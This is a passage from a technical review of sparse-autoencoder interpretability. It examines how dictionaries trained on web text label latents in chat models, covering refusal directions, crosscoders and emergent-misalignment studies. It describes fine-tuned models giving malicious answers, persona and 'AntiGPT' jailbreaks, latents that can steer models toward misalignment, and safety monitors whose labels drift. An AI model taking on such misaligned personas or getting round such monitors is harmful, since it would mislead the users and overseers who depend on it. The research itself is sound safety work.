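The low Intersection Ratios are a reason for caution about relying on labels, but they cover only the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9. On the other tokens, similarity may still explain most of the transfer. The paper gives no Intersection Ratio for those tokens and no baseline for how much the active set changes when an activation moves slightly. The baseline matters because the ratio depends only on which latents are in the active set. A latent ranked 100th in one model and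 101st in the other counts as a complete change, while one that is active in both counts as unchanged even if it fires ten times as strongly in one of them.

The filter causes a more serious problem for the Explained Ratio. The ratio's denominator is the squared distance between the two models' activations, and keeping only tokens with a cosine below 0.9 makes it large, so a value under 1 is fairly easy to get. For activations of equal length, that squared distance is $2(1-\cos\theta)$ times their squared length. Suppose a dictionary's squared error is always 14 per cent of the squared length. The ratio is then 0.14 / 0.20, or 0.7, at a cosine of 0.9, about 0.3 at 0.77, and 3.5 at 0.98, although the dictionary is equally accurate in all three cases. A value under 1 on the filtered tokens does show that the reconstruction stays accurate where the models diverge, which an average over all tokens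 could not establish, but it doesn't show that the dictionary has a latent for everything that changed.

### The refusal case

Galichin and colleagues' most concrete example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Chat training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, which base models do not reliably do. Earlier researchers found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a model refuses. This refusal direction is a chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones.

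Galichin and colleagues measured how much more strongly each latent in the base dictionary fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones at layer 15, in both the base model and the chat model. They took the 64 latents with the largest differences in each model, and only 5 were on both lists. A weighted sum of the chat model's 64 latents had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's 64. In interventions, the direction given by the chat model's sum had substantial control over refusal, much more than the base model's.

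This is evidence that some latents in a web-trained dictionary acquire a role in refusal during chat training. But the comparison changed the prompt as well as the model. The researchers gave the chat model each instruction in its chat template and read the activations at the template's last token, just before the reply. They gave the base model the bare instruction followed by a newline and read the activations at the newline. Some of the 59 latents missing from the base model's list might have appeared on it if the researchers had used the same template for both models. Others may be on the chat model's list only because of the template. Running each model on both formats would have separated the effect of the prompt format from the effect of chat training.

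A cosine of 0.51 means the 64 latents account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest could be spread over thousands of other latents, which would fit the drift account, or it could include directions missing from the web-trained dictionary, which would mean fine-tuning added something new. *Feature Drift* can't distinguish these possibilities because it analyzes the chat model only with the base model's dictionary. Dictionaries trained jointly on a base model and its chat version can be used to look for new directions, and a 2024 study of the refusal direction tested how much the training text matters.

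*Feature Drift* says in its abstract that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts "rather than learning new ones", but in its conclusion it more cautiously calls drift a fuller, "though not exhaustive", account. The evidence supports the cautious version. The paper also doesn't report what any of the 64 latents responded to on web pages, so readers can tell that the lists differ, but not whether a label such as "descriptions of crimes" would have been wrong for the chat model or just incomplete.

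### How many latents move?

Chopra's fine-tuning experiments on Gemma 3 1B did not filter for tokens on which the models disagreed, so they help fill that gap. Latent similarity, which fell in the results described in the previous section, kept falling throughout training. At layer 22, similarity on the inference task was still 0.740 after 400 of the 2,000 training examples. The result of a label check early in a fine-tuning run may therefore not hold for the finished model.

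Chopra also pushed the original model's activations a short way along the main directions in which training had moved them, recorded which latents switched on or off, and looked up their labels on Neuronpedia. For the inference training, four of the ten latents that switched most often at layer 22 had labels about code. For training on school maths problems, five of twenty did. Neither task involves programming. Chopra interprets these latents as providing general structure that fine-tuning reuses. But the labels may have been too narrow from the start, and the latents may always have responded to orderly, step-by-step text, with code as the most striking example. The counts are tiny, and the experiment can't distinguish a latent that drifted from one with a poor label.

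Other results suggest that drift is concentrated in a few latents. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning and found that the changes at layer 25 were mainly in a small subset of latents. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight chat models on good and bad advice. Only 7 to 27 per cent of latents showed any change in average activity, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. But they measured activity on 44 prompts, so a latent that never fires on those prompts counts as unchanged even if fine-tuning altered it.

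These findings are compatible with Chopra's. Cosine similarity gives most weight to the latents that fire most strongly, so large changes in a few of them can lower it even if thousands of others stay the same. Most labels probably stay about as accurate after a short round of fine-tuning as they were before, while a minority become unreliable. The unreliable labels will tend to include those for latents related to whatever the training was meant to change, which are often the latents a safety team wants to read.

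### What drift does to a label

Fine-tuning can change a latent in several ways, with different consequences for its label. If the latent fires on the same inputs at twice the strength, its label is still correct, but an alarm with a threshold set on the base model will go off too often. If it stops firing on some of its old inputs, the label still describes the inputs it does fire on, but a monitor that relies on it will miss the others. If it starts firing on new inputs, the problem is more serious, because the label can be wrong for those inputs while still fitting every example it was based on.

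A hypothetical latent labelled "poisons and toxic substances" fires on 100 snippets in the base model, 90 of which concern poisons. After chat training, it still fires on those 100 snippets, but also on 300 requests for help with fraud, burglary and other things the model has learned to refuse. Only 90 of the 400 firings, or 22.5 per cent, now fit the label. A researcher who rechecked the latent on the original web snippets would find nothing wrong, and one who saw its label on a conversation about fraud would probably dismiss the firing as noise.

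If refusal in Gemma 2 2B works as Galichin and colleagues propose, we should expect this kind of change, in which the latent comes to reflect what the chat model is about to do but its label still describes the base model's input.

### A latent labelled from web pages and chats

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is the best-known attempt to interpret fine-tuned chat models with a base model's dictionary. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using documents from its pretraining data. They then applied it to the post-trained chat version of GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning that version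 on bad advice or insecure code.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" measures each latent's average activity on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, before and after fine-tuning. It ranks the latents by how much their activity increased, then artificially activates each of the top thousand in the original model to see whether the model's answers become malicious. The latent that did most to control misalignment, which the paper calls "toxic persona", ranked tenth.

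The team based that name on much more than the usual handful of web snippets. They read the pretraining documents on which the latent fired most strongly in the base model and found mainly quotations from morally questionable characters. The paper's examples from the public web include captured airmen laughing about the buildings they had attacked and a news item about an award for sexist remarks. The team also ran LMSYS-Chat-1M through the chat model, where the latent fired most strongly on jailbreak prompts, replies to them, and passages that users had called offensive. One example tells the model to play a careers adviser with no concern for ethics or the law. The team then looked at the words the latent promotes, many of which are about killing and attacks. They also read the model's answers with the latent forced on, which resembled those of a comically evil character.

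They chose "persona" because all this evidence suggested that the latent represents a kind of character rather than a topic. To test that interpretation, they had another model search 15,000 jailbreaks for persona jailbreaks, which tell the assistant to become someone without its usual limits. The latent's peak activity separated these from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from the comparison group, so guessing gives 0.5.

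The change in the latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among the fine-tunes on synthetic advice and code that the team compared. When they mixed good and bad training examples, the latent's activity rose clearly with as little as 5 per cent bad data, but misaligned answers appeared only once the bad share reached somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. Forcing the latent on made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and pushing it down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

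This is good evidence that a direction learned from web documents can remain meaningful in a chat model after further training. It is weaker evidence that labels made from web text still hold, because Wang and colleagues used chat examples and steered answers to decide what the latent meant. A label based only on the web examples might have been "offensive or callous remarks, often quoted". That would be roughly right in chat, but it would leave out that the model was being asked to take on a harmful character. Short snippets are probably a poor basis for labelling this latent, since Wang and colleagues note that many of their ten strongest latents track a property of a long passage and fire on words with no obvious connection to that property.

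The latent is also specific to one kind of misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written data sometimes made GPT-4o both incoherent and malicious, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in those models. The team found the latent using prompts chosen to reveal misalignment. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning datasets, it came 58th out of 2.1 million. That is high, but an auditor would still have to recognise its importance from its label, with 57 latents ranked above it.

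### When the web label misses the role

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, used the same dictionary to study latents whose activity fell after training on bad advice. On web pages, the latent with the largest drop fires on what GPT-5 summarised as "instructional explanatory content". In conversations, it fires most strongly on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where no other latent in the dictionary fires as strongly. Artificially activating it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, with almost no incoherent answers.

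OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" latent. In hindsight, its two uses are clearly related, since explanatory web articles sound a lot like ChatGPT. But a reader wouldn't guess from the label "instructional explanatory content" that the latent marks the moment when the model takes on the assistant role, or that a fall in its activity is a warning sign. The label is true of web text but doesn't cover the latent's strongest use in chat.

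A similar overlap appears in smaller models. In *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) looked for persona latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One Llama latent fires both on text about opposites and antonyms and on "AntiGPT" jailbreaks, in which the user tells the assistant to do the reverse of what it normally does. "Opposites" is a fair label for both, but only the chat examples show why the latent matters for safety. Arditi and Chen trained their sparse autoencoders on the chat models, using about 70 per cent pretraining text and 30 per cent chat, and labelled latents from the strongest examples in both. They found much the same kinds of persona as OpenAI, which suggests that these concepts don't depend on one choice of training text, though the paper leaves open how much the mix matters.

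They also found that the ten latents they had selected as relevant to misalignment became considerably more active in a model trained on good advice, though less so than in the one trained on bad advice. Increased activity in a latent with an alarming label therefore does not by itself show that a model has become misaligned. Vetter and colleagues address this by comparing two fine-tuned models, one trained on harmful advice and one on sound advice from the same field, so that changes common to both cancel out.

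Vetter and colleagues also worked from chat back to the web, running a million web documents through the models to find what activated 23 latents that could induce misalignment. A latent in Gemma 3 27B labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" responded to fictional villains, often on fan sites. Latents connected with sarcasm fired on documents about many subjects that shared a mocking tone. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the role of the assistant, rather than create a new one. If so, the label "fictional villains" can still describe the character accurately, but it leaves out that the assistant now plays it.

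Their experiments also roughly measure how useful labels are in this setting. They used labels to select 126 promising latents from those that had shifted most, and 25 of them induced misalignment when forced on. As a control, they tested 50 random latents from the same pool in each of three models. For each latent, they measured the highest misalignment rate it could produce without making the answers incoherent. This rate averaged 0.06 to 0.20 per cent for the random latents and 2.22 to 4.63 per cent for the selected ones. The labels clearly helped to find the latents that mattered, but about four out of five latents with a suspicious label didn't induce misalignment.

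A list of such latents can also go out of date. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) found that suppressing a fixed set of misalignment latents during fine-tuning worked at first, but misalignment could return with longer training, apparently through other latents or layers.

### The same direction with a different effect

Reasoning models often stop partway through a problem and try another approach, which is called backtracking. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in a reasoning model built from Llama-3.1-8B in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They ran the reasoning model's written solutions through both that model and the base model. For each model, they averaged the activations from shortly before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding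 the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more often, but adding either direction to the base model's activations did not make it backtrack.

Both models had a similar direction on the same text, and the main change was in how the later layers used it. Galichin and colleagues cite this result as support for feature drift, but drift is slightly different because it is a change in when a latent fires. In terms of the four senses of "keeping its meaning", the direction may have kept its inputs and changed its effect, so a test that only compared where it was active could miss the change.

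The result comes from one model and concerns an averaged direction rather than a dictionary latent. The direction was active across much of the text and did not reliably coincide with backtracking, so Ward and colleagues think it is one of several signals that work together. The result is still a reason to be particularly careful, after fine-tuning, with labels that describe a latent's effect. The label "makes the model reconsider" would have been false of this direction in the base model and true in the reasoning model, even if a description of the text on which it was active had fitted both.

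## Which chat concepts does a dictionary trained on web text miss?

Drift affects the latents a dictionary has, but a dictionary can also lack a latent for a concept that a chat model represents. The concept then appears only as a mixture of latents labelled for other subjects. The best evidence is about refusal, and it suggests that a dictionary trained on web text can lack a latent for "the user has just asked for something harmful" even if it has one for harmful things in general.

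### A target known in advance

To show that a dictionary misses a concept, researchers need evidence from outside the dictionary that the model represents it, because inspecting the latents only reveals what the dictionary has. Refusal is one concept with such evidence. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the candidate that best controlled whether the model refused.

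Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues followed their July 2024 swapping experiment with *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (November 2024), which used the refusal direction to test dictionaries. The work began after Krzyzanowski found, disappointingly, that the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B was spread over many latents of a dictionary trained on pretraining text. If a dictionary has a latent for what the direction represents, one or a few latents should be enough to rebuild the direction.

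### Two dictionaries for one model

Kissane and colleagues trained two dictionaries on a middle layer of the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one using text from the Pile and the other using conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each has 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. Both corpora were put into Qwen's chat template. Each Pile document took the place of the user's message and was followed by the marker that opens the assistant's turn, while the LMSYS conversations kept both the message and the reply. The Pile dictionary's training data therefore included many control tokens, so a lack of exposure to them can't explain its failures.

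| Dictionary trained on | Tested on | L0 | Added loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |

Each dictionary does better on its own kind of text. On chat, the Pile dictionary explains about 6 percentage points less of the variance and uses about a third more latents per token. Few people would reject a dictionary over these differences, and they don't indicate that any particular concept is missing.

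### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The more specific test used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Let $r$ be the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. The team passed the activations through a dictionary and took the difference between the average reconstructions for the two groups. The decoder bias cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = W_{dec}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \overline{f(x)}_{harmful} - \overline{f(x)}_{harmless}$$

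Each entry of $\mu$ is how much more strongly one latent fires at the end of harmful instructions than of harmless ones. The team compared $\hat{r}$ with $r$ by cosine similarity and by relative error, which is the squared distance between them divided by the squared length of $r$. The LMSYS dictionary did clearly better on both measures.

Neither score depends on how many latents share the work. For a third test, the team took the $k$ latents with the largest entries in $\mu$, positive or negative, and used linear regression to find the weights $c_i$ that bring their decoder directions $d_i$ as close as possible to $r$:

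$$E_k = \min_{c}\ \frac{\lVert r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i d_i \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

The toy dictionary from the first section illustrates this measure. Suppose the refusal direction is (3, 4). The third latent's direction, (0.6, 0.8), points the same way, so that latent alone rebuilds it without error. If the dictionary lacked that latent, the best single choice would be (0, 1), which leaves (3, 0) unexplained and gives a relative error of 9/25, or 0.36. Adding (1, 0) removes the error but splits the concept between two latents, and an accurate label for either one would not describe the concept.

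It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to outperform a single latent from the LMSYS dictionary. So the Pile dictionary captured part of the refusal direction, but spread it across too many latents for anyone to recognise it from a few labels.

### The top latents side by side

The team then read the text that most strongly activated the three most important latents in each dictionary. The number in brackets is each latent's entry in $\mu$, so a negative number means the latent fires more on harmless instructions.

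| LMSYS dictionary | Pile dictionary |
|---|---|
| Control tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal (1.55) | Control tokens, often at the end of an assistant's reply (1.18) |
| The same, often after requests with sexual content (0.92) | Newlines and sometimes control tokens, often in text about chemistry (0.99) |
| Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction (−0.79) | Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction (−0.84) |

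The latents in the LMSYS column form a readable account of refusal, with two for requests the model is about to decline and one for requests it is about to answer. A reader would have little reason to connect the first two latents of the Pile dictionary with refusal.

Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions come from a quick reading. The examples for both dictionaries came from about 4 million tokens of LMSYS chat text, so the Pile latents were also described from chat. Labels written from web snippets would probably have been even less informative.

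The top Pile latent is odd because the Pile dictionary was trained on text with no assistant replies. One possible explanation is that a web document followed by an end-of-turn marker looks more like an assistant's answer than a user's request. The latent may mark the end of a long exposition, which in conversations is usually the end of a reply.

### When "references to harm" is true but not enough

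The team also compared the refusal direction with the closest single latent in each dictionary. The LMSYS dictionary's match was much closer than the Pile dictionary's. The Pile latent fired on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appeared in a message, and the team described it as a coarser latent for "referring to harm".

That label could pass every test of whether it predicts when the latent fires and still mislead someone looking for harmful requests. Suppose one user asks how to make a bomb, another wants help with an essay about bomb disposal in 1941, and a third asks for a letter that will frighten an elderly neighbour into selling her house. A latent for references to harm would fire on the first two messages, and its label would correctly describe both. A latent for requests that the model should decline would fire on the first and third. Both latents would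 fire on bomb requests and neither on cake recipes, so a test set made up of those two kinds of message could not distinguish them.

Work on other models has found refusal under similarly indirect labels. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) lists latents connected with refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries trained on the base model. Their automatic labels mention advertising and promotional content, the safe use of products, and violence and the consequences of conflict. The snippets behind these labels include warnings to proceed with extreme caution and advice that only a specialist should do a job. "Product safety" is a fair description of such a latent on web text. It makes sense that a model would use the same direction when being cautious with a user, but a reader who didn't already know that wouldn't see refusal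 in the label. Yeo and colleagues chose their latents by their effect on the model, and warn that choosing by label could turn up latents unrelated to refusal.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* breaks down a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B with a dictionary trained on the base model, and finds latents for tones of voice. The latents that best separate refusals from wrong answers include ones for hedging, official-sounding deference, polite phrasing, the first person and apology. Only one of them promotes the word "As", with which the model's refusals typically begin. All these tones are common in web text such as customer service replies and formal letters. This dictionary seems to represent refusal as a combination of tones it learned from other kinds of text. The paper also finds no latent that marks confabulation, meaning a made-up answer presented as fact.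 A list of latents can't show whether the model has no such direction or the dictionary failed to learn it, so that question remains open.

### Why a rare concept gets no latent

Kissane and colleagues attribute their result to frequency. Writing about harmful things is common on the web, but instructions to do something harmful are much rarer, and a dictionary has a limited number of latents.

Suppose a concept is present on a share $p$ of tokens, and a latent of its own would reduce the training loss on those tokens by $g$ on average. That latent would reduce the average loss over all tokens by $p \times g$. When the number of latents is fixed, training favours those with the largest $p \times g$.

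Suppose, with invented numbers, that one web token in a million ends a harmful request, and that a dedicated latent would reduce the loss there by 20 units. Averaged over all tokens, that reduction is 0.00002. A broad latent for references to harm reduces the loss by only 5 units but applies to one token in 2,000, so its average reduction is 0.0025, or 125 times as much. In chat text, where one token in 5,000 might end a harmful request, the dedicated latent's average reduction is 0.004, which is more than the broad latent's. The broad latent also reconstructs part of the activation on harmful requests, which leaves less error for a dedicated latent to remove.

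Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, summarise a rule of thumb from earlier research on a large commercial model that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may take a dictionary with a billion latents. If the rule extends to small dictionaries, one with 32,768 latents would tend to miss concepts that appear less than about once in 33,000 tokens. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar gap for images. A dictionary trained on bird photographs learned no latent for purple underparts, which very few of the photographs showed.

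Concepts that are rare in a dictionary's training text are usually rare in the model's training text too, so a correlation between frequency and coverage could arise because the model itself represents rare concepts poorly. Muhamed and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the dictionary's data. They took a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B, trained on web text, and trained it further on 13.9 million tokens about physics retrieved from the same web corpus. The words its latents most strongly promoted then included many more of the rare words in physics papers than those of a copy trained further on the whole corpus. This measures the words that latents promote rather than the text on which they fire, but it shows that the choice of training text can change which rare concepts a dictionary of fixed size covers.

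The two Qwen dictionaries also share a model, so their difference must come from the text. The two corpora differ in more than the number of harmful requests, since only LMSYS contains real user messages and replies. Training on the replies was not necessary for the advantage, because a dictionary trained on only the LMSYS instructions, with just 100 million tokens, still rebuilt the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did.

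Making the dictionary larger might also help it capture concepts that are rare in web text. Kissane and colleagues proposed this but did not try it. Wang and colleagues found the "toxic persona" latent in a GPT-4o dictionary that was trained on pretraining documents and has about 64 times as many latents as the Qwen dictionaries. But callous characters are common on the web, so a much smaller dictionary might have had that latent too. A better test would be to search web-trained dictionaries of several sizes, all for the same model, for a latent that fires at the end of a harmful request.

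### The text matters more than the model

Kissane and colleagues trained two more dictionaries on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, with the same two corpora, template and settings, to test whether the model or the text matters more for refusal. They scored all four dictionaries against the chat model's refusal direction.

The dictionary trained on the base model with LMSYS text rebuilt the refusal direction better than the one trained on the chat model with Pile text, and it had a single latent closer to that direction than any latent in the other dictionary. It did better despite never having been trained on the chat model's activations, because its training text contained situations where refusal comes up.

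Other work by the same team, cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. Chat training therefore doesn't create refusal from nothing, which helps explain the result above. The base model probably already has a similar direction, and conversations activate it often enough for a dictionary to learn it.

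The result agrees with Galichin and colleagues' finding that a base dictionary loses more explained variance from unfamiliar text than from changed weights. It also suggests that, at least for refusal, the low-compute repair from July 2024 addressed the smaller problem, the changed weights, because it still used text from the Pile.

### How far the result extends

These results come from one model with half a billion parameters, one dictionary design and one concept. The team also trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and text, although latents can differ considerably between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that the older design, which Kissane and colleagues used, varies less between runs than a newer one. The gap between one latent and 32 seems too large to be due to variation between runs, but the ranking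 in the crossed comparison is less certain.

In a related test on Gemma 2 2B, Yeo and colleagues took dictionaries trained on the base model and pretraining text and trained them further on LMSYS chats. The cosine similarity between the reconstructed refusal direction and the true one rose from 0.86 to 0.98, which means the share of squared length missing from the reconstruction fell from about 26 per cent to 4 per cent. The further training adapted the dictionaries to both the chat model and chat text, so the gain can't be attributed to the text alone.

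The similarity of 0.86 uses every latent that fires, whereas Galichin and colleagues got 0.51 in the same model from a selection of 64. The dictionaries and prompts also differed, but both numbers fit Krzyzanowski's original observation that much of the direction is present but spread across many latents.

Evidence from a larger model is more favourable to web text. Joad and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma 2 9B using Google's chat-model dictionaries, which Lieberum and colleagues had trained on pretraining documents wrapped in the chat format, the same combination that did poorly on Qwen. They selected the ten latents that fired much more often before refusals than before normal answers. Adding the average of these latents' directions made Gemma refuse 71 to 100 per cent of the prompts it was supposed to decline, up from half, while random sets of latents had much weaker effects. The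 dictionary clearly has latents that influence refusal, but the same intervention also made the model refuse most harmless prompts. The experiment had no dictionary trained on chat text for comparison, so it can't show how much the web-trained one still misses.

Joad and colleagues also show that "refusal" covers more than the harmful requests in the Qwen test. They computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information, and harmless prompts that the model wrongly declines. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. A small set of latents was active across the categories, and many others were active in only one or a few. By the frequency argument, a web-trained dictionary might do well on some of these categories and badly on others. For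 instance, apologies for missing information are more common on the web than statements that the writer has no body.

Labels for the core latents can also depend on which dataset the examples come from. Joad and colleagues had a language model describe these latents from examples in each dataset. It described several as being about harm when the examples came from a benchmark of unsafe requests, and about the limits of a model's abilities when they came from a benchmark of requests a model can't or shouldn't fulfil. Both sets of examples were prompts to an assistant, so anyone training or labelling on "chat text" still has to decide which kinds of conversation to include.

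## What do the chat template and turn structure do to latents?

A chat template adds the same few control tokens to every turn, while web text rarely contains them. Many of the latents that distinguish a chat model from its base model fire largely on these tokens. A label written from web snippets can miss what such a latent indicates on control tokens, because the snippets contain no examples of it firing there.

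### Why the markers matter

In most language models, the activation at a token can depend only on that token and the text before it. The tokens that close a user's message and open the reply come after the whole request and just before the model starts to answer, so they are a convenient place to gather a summary of the turn. These tokens are the same in every conversation, so any difference in their activations between two conversations must come from the earlier text.

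*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains linear probes on activations at the template's last few tokens to predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will solve a problem. In Qwen2.5 these tokens are an end-of-message marker, a newline, a start-of-message marker, the word "assistant" and another newline. DeepSeek-R1 has only an assistant marker, a marker that opens its reasoning and a newline, so the fourth token from the end is part of the user's message in DeepSeek-R1 but a newline in Qwen2.5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that positions counted this way are not comparable across templates. The same problem applies when comparing latents between model families.

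### One dictionary for two models

To look for concepts that chat training adds, researchers can train a single dictionary on a base model and its chat version together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this design, called a crosscoder, in 2024. Both models process the same text, and the encoder combines their activations at each token:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{base} \cdot h^{base}(x) + e_j^{chat} \cdot h^{chat}(x) + b_j\right)$$

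ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent $j$ therefore has one strength, but it has a separate decoder direction for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{h}^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

If only the chat model uses a concept, the latent's base direction doesn't help to reconstruct anything, and training should shrink it to length zero. Researchers can then sort latents by comparing the two lengths:

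$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{base}\rVert)} + 1\right)$$

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) trains crosscoders with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 100 million tokens of web text and the same amount of chat. It scores each latent from 0 to 1 by comparing the lengths of its directions in the two models. A score of 0 means that only the base model has a direction, 0.5 means that the lengths are equal, and 1 means that only the chat model has one. The paper calls latents above 0.9 "chat-only". Training with the usual sparsity penalty produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them represented something that the base model has too.

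### How the usual penalty misleads

The usual penalty on each latent is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, $f_j(\lVert d_j^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{chat}\rVert)$. Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty produces latents that wrongly appear to be chat-only.

They call one of them Complete Shrinkage, which makes a latent look chat-only when its concept is present in both models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept has size 2 in the chat model's activations and 0.5 in the base model's, and that its latent fires at 1 whenever the concept is present. With a squared error and a penalty weight of 1.2, a decoder direction of length $d$ for a concept of size $a$ gives a loss of $(a-d)^2 + 1.2d$. The length that minimizes this loss is $a - 0.6$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore gets length 1.4 and the base direction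 gets zero, so the latent counts as chat-only.

The other is Latent Decoupling, where the crosscoder splits a concept shared by both models into two latents, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. If the concept has size 1 in both models and each direction has length 1, the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 for one shared latent and 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2 for two separate latents. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may learn the misleading pair.

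Latent scaling is a test for both problems. For each chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues find the multiplier $\beta$ that makes its chat direction fit a target $y$ as closely as possible:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{chat} - y_i \right\rVert^2$$

The test for shrinkage computes $\beta$ for each model on what remains of its activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents, then divides the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.5/2, or 0.25, which exceeds the cutoff of 0.2. The test for decoupling computes the same ratio using each model's reconstruction instead. In the decoupling example, the second latent supplies the same direction at full strength in the base reconstruction, so the ratio is 1, above the cutoff of 0.5. A latent counts as specific to the chat model only if it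 falls below both cutoffs.

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the $n \times k$ strongest latent activations in a batch of $n$ tokens. It ranks them by activation multiplied by the latent's summed decoder lengths. It doesn't penalise the lengths themselves, so training no longer pushes a useful base direction to zero. Splitting a concept between two latents uses two of the $n \times k$ places instead of one, so training favours the shared latent.

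The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, and most of them passed both tests. These 134 don't include everything chat training added, because BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta$ to the 3,176 from the original crosscoder. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every cutoff they tried. They found the same pattern in two Llama 3 models.

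Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places. Their original crosscoder contained 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. The feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe would produce this pattern in a crosscoder.

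### What the surviving latents do

Minder and colleagues read examples of the BatchTopK latents and then wrote short prompts to check their descriptions. These are four of the latents, with the peak strength on two contrasting prompts:

| The latent fires on | Share of firing on template tokens | Fires | Doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for detail | 93% | "a detailed recipe" for apple cake (82) | a one-sentence recipe (0) |
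| Requests to rewrite something | 59% | a request to rewrite a question about Bern (69) | the question alone (0) |
| Questions that need information the model lacks | 39% | the current gold price (52) | what determines the gold price (0) |
| Requests for harmful instructions | 27% | how to build a bomb (76) | why men are "so evil" (0) |

These latents track what the user wants from the model, and they can switch on or off while the subject matter stays almost the same. A labelling model that saw only articles about cakes and gold would have little chance of finding these descriptions.

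About 40 per cent of the 134 chat-only latents fire mostly on template tokens, and 67 per cent fire there at least a third of the time. Another latent, which marks that the model has just refused, fires on template tokens 97 per cent of the time. The refusal latents that Kissane and colleagues found in Qwen also fired on control tokens.

To test whether these positions affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues ran 512 conversations through the chat model but replaced its middle-layer activations with the base model's everywhere except on template tokens. They measured the change in the chat model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match. The divergence was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 over nine tokens near the start. These values were as low as, or slightly lower than, those from adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents to the base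 activations at every token, which had halved the divergence near the start of the reply. So a few template positions carry much of the difference between the two models, though a good deal remains elsewhere.

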